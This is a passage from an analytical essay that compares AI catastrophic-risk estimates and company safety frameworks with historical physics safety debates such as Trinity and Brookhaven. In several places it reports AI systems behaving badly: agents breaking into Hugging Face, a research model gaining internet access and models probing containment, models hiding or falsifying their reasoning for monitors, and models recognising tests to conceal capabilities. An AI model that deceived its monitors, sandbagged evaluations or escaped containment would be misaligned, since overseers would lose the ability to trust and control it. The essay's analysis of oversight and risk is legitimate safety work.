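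He objects most to the claim that the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic thought of those eight and then prepared for them, so its success against them is poor evidence of how it would handle one it missed. His example is from the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks most of the damage was a side effect of the agents pursuing other goals, whereas Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm.

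### What OpenAI requires before it proceeds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to a set of conditions than to a risk rating. It sorts models by capability. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattack. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Meeting the threshold means that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can demonstrate this ability by getting the model to use it.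 It is much harder to demonstrate that the safeguards minimise the risk "sufficiently", which is a separate judgement.

Later that month OpenAI proposed going further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complications.

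By November it had introduced safety cases and a system of reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release:

- During research, models train without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
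- Before and during use by staff, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.
- For release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

The company had reason to focus on containment. It had just paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

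Some of these requirements are easier to check than anything in Anthropic's table. An outsider could time whether a job stops within 35 seconds, but that would not show how likely someone is to notice a problem and give the order in time. A review ends in permission to proceed or a refusal, and does not have to produce a probability. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision with the company. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

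### Who checks the companies

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and other material. Its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to censor the review or stop its publication but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits after the company commented but changed none of their conclusions.

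The review came out on 20 October, three months after the period it covers. Anthropic's staff had by then long been working with Mythos 5 and Model 2, so the review could influence later decisions but not the original one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request one. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not done so for the August report. The report includes a review by Claude, which raised the concern that training might teach models to do well on the tests Anthropic uses to judge their alignment. Publishing that concern is useful, but Claude's review of Claude models is hardly independent.

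METR has also carried out an assessment with its own questions, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside their developers' control. It was a trial of the method and covered only the month from 16 February to 16 March. Because METR assessed the four companies together, none of them could decide alone which dangers to include.

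In November OpenAI began letting outside researchers work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication of the results, but OpenAI still picks the assessors. Posner and Johnson raised much the same problems about the collider reviews, where the laboratories picked assessors with a stake in the machine.

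On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by the same date the companies are to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

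Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) points out that the agreement is not binding. An auditor who starts in December may also have to wait a month for minimum standards to audit against. Even a strict audit would probably judge only whether the controls exist and work. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, the auditor would also need to know how likely the models are to defeat those controls, and Anthropic could describe that likelihood only in words.

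### What employees told Axios

Some of the people closest to the newest models are more worried than the official documents suggest. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The article is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

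The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is right, it is directly relevant to the claim that Anthropic's August argument mostly depends on. But that claim was about Mythos 5 and Model 2 in July, and may have been true of them even if it is false of their successors.

This is testimony, like Segrè's memory of his unease before Trinity, and it gives no estimate or bound. The employees' verdict concerns public release, while Anthropic's August rating also covered use inside the company, so both could be correct. Axios does not name the sources or say how many employees disagree with them, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen tests that outsiders have not, and they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

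OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees at both companies have been debating whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use, which would also affect who examines them. The risk assessment process OpenAI described in May 2026 covers released models, but covers internal models only in some cases. Its November rules require a review before staff can use a model, and OpenAI decides whether the model passes.

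## What the physics cases imply for AI, and where the comparison fails

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew that the air would burn only if fusion released energy faster than radiation carried it away. Nobody can yet state a comparably exact condition under which an AI system would take control from people or kill them. AI companies are worse placed than the physicists in this and several other respects, but they can also do some things the physicists could not.

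### What investigators can calculate and test

With a theory of the danger, investigators know what to measure. Zucker and Reynolds measured how readily nitrogen fuses because the ignition argument depended on it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that warnings about AI lack such a theory. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. Everyone is exposed, but people who warn of extinction often describe the hazard only as "AI". Brookhaven's critics, by contrast, could describe a dangerous strangelet, so physicists could argue about its charge, size and lifetime separately.

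*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that for the most advanced AI, nobody can even list all the events that would need a probability. It recommends inventing plausible catastrophes in detail, analysing how likely each is and how much damage it would do, and then repeating the process.

Physicists could not list every danger either, and their theory of strange matter was incomplete. But nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls such testing largely circular, because the results are reliable only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive the testers.

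AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because as far as anyone knows, nature has never produced a machine more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, look at the substitutes that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They find that none helps estimate the chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI or loses control of it. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often an impact large enough to threaten humanity should occur.

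AI developers have one similar advantage. They can test weaker systems before they build stronger ones, and their failures so far have been small enough to study. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, which might reveal something about the larger ones.

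In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that future deaths from AI can be extrapolated from past ones. titotal argues that AI has killed too few people to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology instead of the future systems that people fear. This is a good objection to extrapolating a number, but even without a trend, a small failure can expose a broken safeguard, as when Anthropic found that a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet.

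### Safeguards, repeated decisions and outsiders

Giddings and Mangano's layered arguments about black holes were useful partly because a mistake in one could make another stronger. AI safeguards are more likely to fail together. Suppose a company uses three checks, each of which misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are independent, one in 1,000 will get past all three. But if one in 20 is deceptive enough to defeat every check, at least 50 times as many will get through.

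AI companies can also add safeguards that do not depend on detecting deception, such as cutting a model off from the internet, and can pay people to try to break those safeguards. The physicists could only add more arguments, because no physical barrier would have stopped a strangelet or a bubble of new vacuum.

Trinity required one decision, whereas AI companies decide again with every model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

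0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

To keep the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.06 per cent. The risks are not really independent, since a method that keeps one model safe may work on the next. But more capable models may also be more dangerous.

No single organisation makes all the decisions about AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which points out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The American government could have cancelled Trinity knowing that nobody else was about to test a bomb, whereas an AI company that stops may only hand the lead to a competitor. However, AI developers get another chance to stop with each new model, knowing how the last one behaved.

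Outsiders will find safety claims harder to check for AI than they did for the colliders. Kent and Dar's group found flaws in the Brookhaven review because it relied on published physics, which they could check without access to the machine. Checking a company's claims about an unreleased model requires access to the model, the test records and the staff. Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for outside evaluators to work inside all the leading companies. That would be more scrutiny than Los Alamos had, since no outsider could see its calculation before the Trinity test.

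### Doubt applied to three AI estimates

Suppose a company argues that its new model has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. The argument relies on tests that the model might recognise, so suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

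That is one in 1,000, a thousand times the company's figure. If the company claimed one in a billion instead, the result would barely change. Cutting the chance that its argument is unsound from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the risk to about one in 90,000. But the 1 per cent risk assumed if the argument is unsound is only a guess. If it were one in 100,000, with the original 10 per cent chance of an unsound argument, the corrected risk would be about two in a million.

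Higher estimates are affected differently. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently called 10 per cent "not unreasonable", though Harford notes that he also said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Suppose one person accepts an argument for 10 per cent and another accepts an argument for 90 per cent, but both would otherwise believe 5 per cent, the median in Grace's survey.

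| Figure the argument gives | Risk if the argument fails | Result if it has a 10 per cent chance of failing | Result if it has a 50 per cent chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 81.5 per cent | 47.5 per cent |

Serious doubt about the 90 per cent estimate roughly halves it, to 47.5 per cent, but few people who would refuse to proceed at 90 per cent would agree at 47.5. Correcting the company's claim is more likely to change a decision, because it raises the risk from a level that some people would accept to one that most would not.

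A very high estimate usually relies on several steps. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. It argues that AI can go well beyond human ability, that such systems will very likely pursue goals, that these goals will very likely be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. For all four steps to hold with 90 per cent probability, each would need a probability of about 97 per cent, given the ones before it. If each had a probability of 90 per cent, the total would be 66 per cent. Even if one step is wrong, AI could still cause a disaster in some other way.

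A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 if the hidden sides are like the visible ones, but it could be as low as 1/6 if they are all blank or as high as 4/6 if they all have stars. Lohn calls the lower bound "Belief" and the upper bound "Plausibility". The gap between them comes from the person's ignorance of the hidden sides.

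Under Lohn's method, an estimate of 25 per cent could mean that an expert is 25 per cent certain of catastrophe and 75 per cent certain that there will be none. It could also mean that the expert is 0.1 per cent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certain that there will be none, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6 per cent. He suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers would not be enough to decide what to do, but they would show whether more research could change the estimate much.

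### Price's low bar

The Cambridge philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. He thought the editors needed to be extremely sure that the danger was unreal before giving this advice, and that they could not possibly have had the expertise to be that sure.

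Price bases his limit on aviation, where about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year make roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI that might destroy humanity. The ceiling is far from strict, since a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year was 100 million times lower. Price does not say whether his ceiling applies to each model, each year or all AI development.

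He answers two objections. The first is that AI risk probabilities have no objective basis. He replies that decision-makers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that acting on tiny probabilities could mean forbidding almost anything. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

A harder objection is that Price's principle also applies to holding back. Aaronson argues that AI might save humanity from other threats. If stopping AI had even a one in ten million chance of leading to extinction, that risk would deserve attention too. The principle is therefore a good reason to investigate AI risk and to criticize people who dismiss it, but it cannot determine whether to proceed.

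### Häggström's taxi

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that AI companies should stop. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He thinks AI companies have even more reason to hold back, because far more lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability, and the companies have not asked the people they endanger.

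He would accept a 10⁻³⁰ chance of global catastrophe, since crossing a street is probably more likely than that to cause one. If the chance were one in a million, a new model would kill 8,000 people on average. He gives this figure great weight but does not say it makes the risk impermissible, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He does not name a limit, but he judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages, far above any limit he would accept, and says the companies have to show that it is small.

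The medical standard of consent is hard to apply to AI risk. A patient can refuse treatment, but no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters make AI risk a central issue.

The taxi passengers lose only five minutes by waiting. If Aaronson is right, humanity could lose much more, because AI might protect it from other dangers. But those dangers would have to be large to justify a 2 per cent risk. Asteroids pose an extinction risk of perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year, which would take 20 million years to add up to 2 per cent. Only man-made threats such as nuclear war or engineered diseases could pose that much risk during a delay of a few years, and the estimates for those are rough too. Häggström's conclusion also depends on his double-digit risk estimate, which he presents as a personal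 judgement. If the risk were one in a billion, a release would cause eight expected deaths, and his case would be much weaker.

### Policy without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a theory, but neither method works for AI extinction risk. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people it restricts, and cannot do so with a guess.

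A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that they can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is otherwise perfect but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing which of the two was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

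They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. This is the best objection to their position, because a government that leaves development unrestricted is also relying on a judgement about the risk.

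*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a different reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold forecasters to account and as a supplement to scenarios. The accountability argument works for predictions about AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but not for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them.

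Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now emphasise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. They call AI transformative and expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides making the models themselves safe. Nobody could have made the Earth resilient to a burning atmosphere, but society can prepare for many AI dangers, such as cyberattacks. Preparation would help much less against a system that could overpower the defences.

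### The physics cases as false alarms

Bethe regarded atmospheric ignition as a false alarm, and most physicists now see the collider scares the same way. In each case, someone raised a frightening possibility, and physicists analyzed it and found it impossible or extremely implausible. On this reading, people who worry about AI should expect the same result.

Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, dismisses human extinction from AI on similar grounds, though without citing the physics cases. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. If he is right, current warnings are premature. But a safety argument that depends on people being unable to build something can go out of date quickly, as the Brookhaven reviewers' dismissal of black holes did.

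Physicists had to work to show that the alarms were false, and at Trinity they did some of that work after the test it was supposed to justify. These cases are therefore a good reason to investigate AI risk carefully, but they do not show what we would find. They are also a biased sample, because nobody would have survived to study an experiment that destroyed the world (the observer selection effect).

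### Two stories about Trinity

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report on atmospheric ignition thirteen months after Trinity, yet Häggström quotes its last sentence, which calls further work "highly desirable", and writes that the test went ahead despite this. His account is similar to the popular story, which Zhao repeats in his comment on the petition, that physicists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. Häggström also compares the sentence with OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which found that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that this needed more research. The wording is similar, but OpenAI published its warning alongside the model.

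The surviving evidence suggests that most of the theorists had concluded by July 1945 that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had measured the most important cross section, so they accepted some doubt on everyone else's behalf. But no document from before the test shows that anyone calculated a real chance of disaster and decided to take it. The often-quoted figures, three in a million and 10 per cent, both come from much later accounts.

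In the other story, the physicists are an example for AI companies to follow because they calculated the danger before they proceeded. Tegmark used this story in 2025 when he asked companies to calculate their chance of losing control. It is partly true. Bethe and Konopinski worked on the problem before the test, but as far as anyone knows, they never calculated a probability, which is what Tegmark wants from the companies.

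AI companies also address the question in their risk reports. But unlike Los Alamos, they have no argument that connects measurable quantities to the disaster. If a company followed Tegmark's advice and produced a precise number without such an argument, that number would be less informative than the 1946 safety factor, even though the safety factor was not a probability.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One example is the idea of a race. The Americans began by racing Germany to build the bomb, but went ahead with the Trinity test after Germany had surrendered. People who say that the United States must take risks with AI to beat China should therefore keep checking what China is doing. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any more willing to destroy the world than American ones.

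### What people do with the numbers

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Warnings from Anthropic staff drew what Newport calls a "tsunami of media attention". Ferguson writes that within days Amodei was calling for slower progress and nearly everyone seemed to agree, which Ferguson considered a bad sign.

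Estimates seem to have led to caution here, but they were not the only possible cause. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, attributes that month's alarm to the break-in at Hugging Face and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warnings evidently did not make President Trump more cautious, since he told the United Nations in the same month that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

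An estimate can also sound more reassuring than it should. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. The AI forecasters in the project Harford describes put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a billion deaths amounts to 50 million expected deaths, even if it sounds mild beside predictions of extinction. The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake with their "comfortable margin".

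There are also signs of resignation, though this may be due more to competition than to the estimates. Häggström notes that Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent and that his company continues to build more powerful models. Häggström thinks companies do this partly because they believe someone else will build them anyway. Bensinger and colleagues are far more pessimistic than Amodei about current methods, yet they insist that governments can still prevent a catastrophe.

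None of these episodes was a controlled test of how a risk estimate affects what people support. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give similar groups different estimates and compare what they then supported.

The effect may also depend on whether the figure already accounts for how people will respond. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but they would still have to deflect it. Similarly, someone who hears an overall estimate of 90 per cent for AI could conclude that nothing will help, even if the figure is that high only because the forecaster expected nobody to try. To decide whether to proceed, people need separate estimates of the risk if they go ahead and if they wait.
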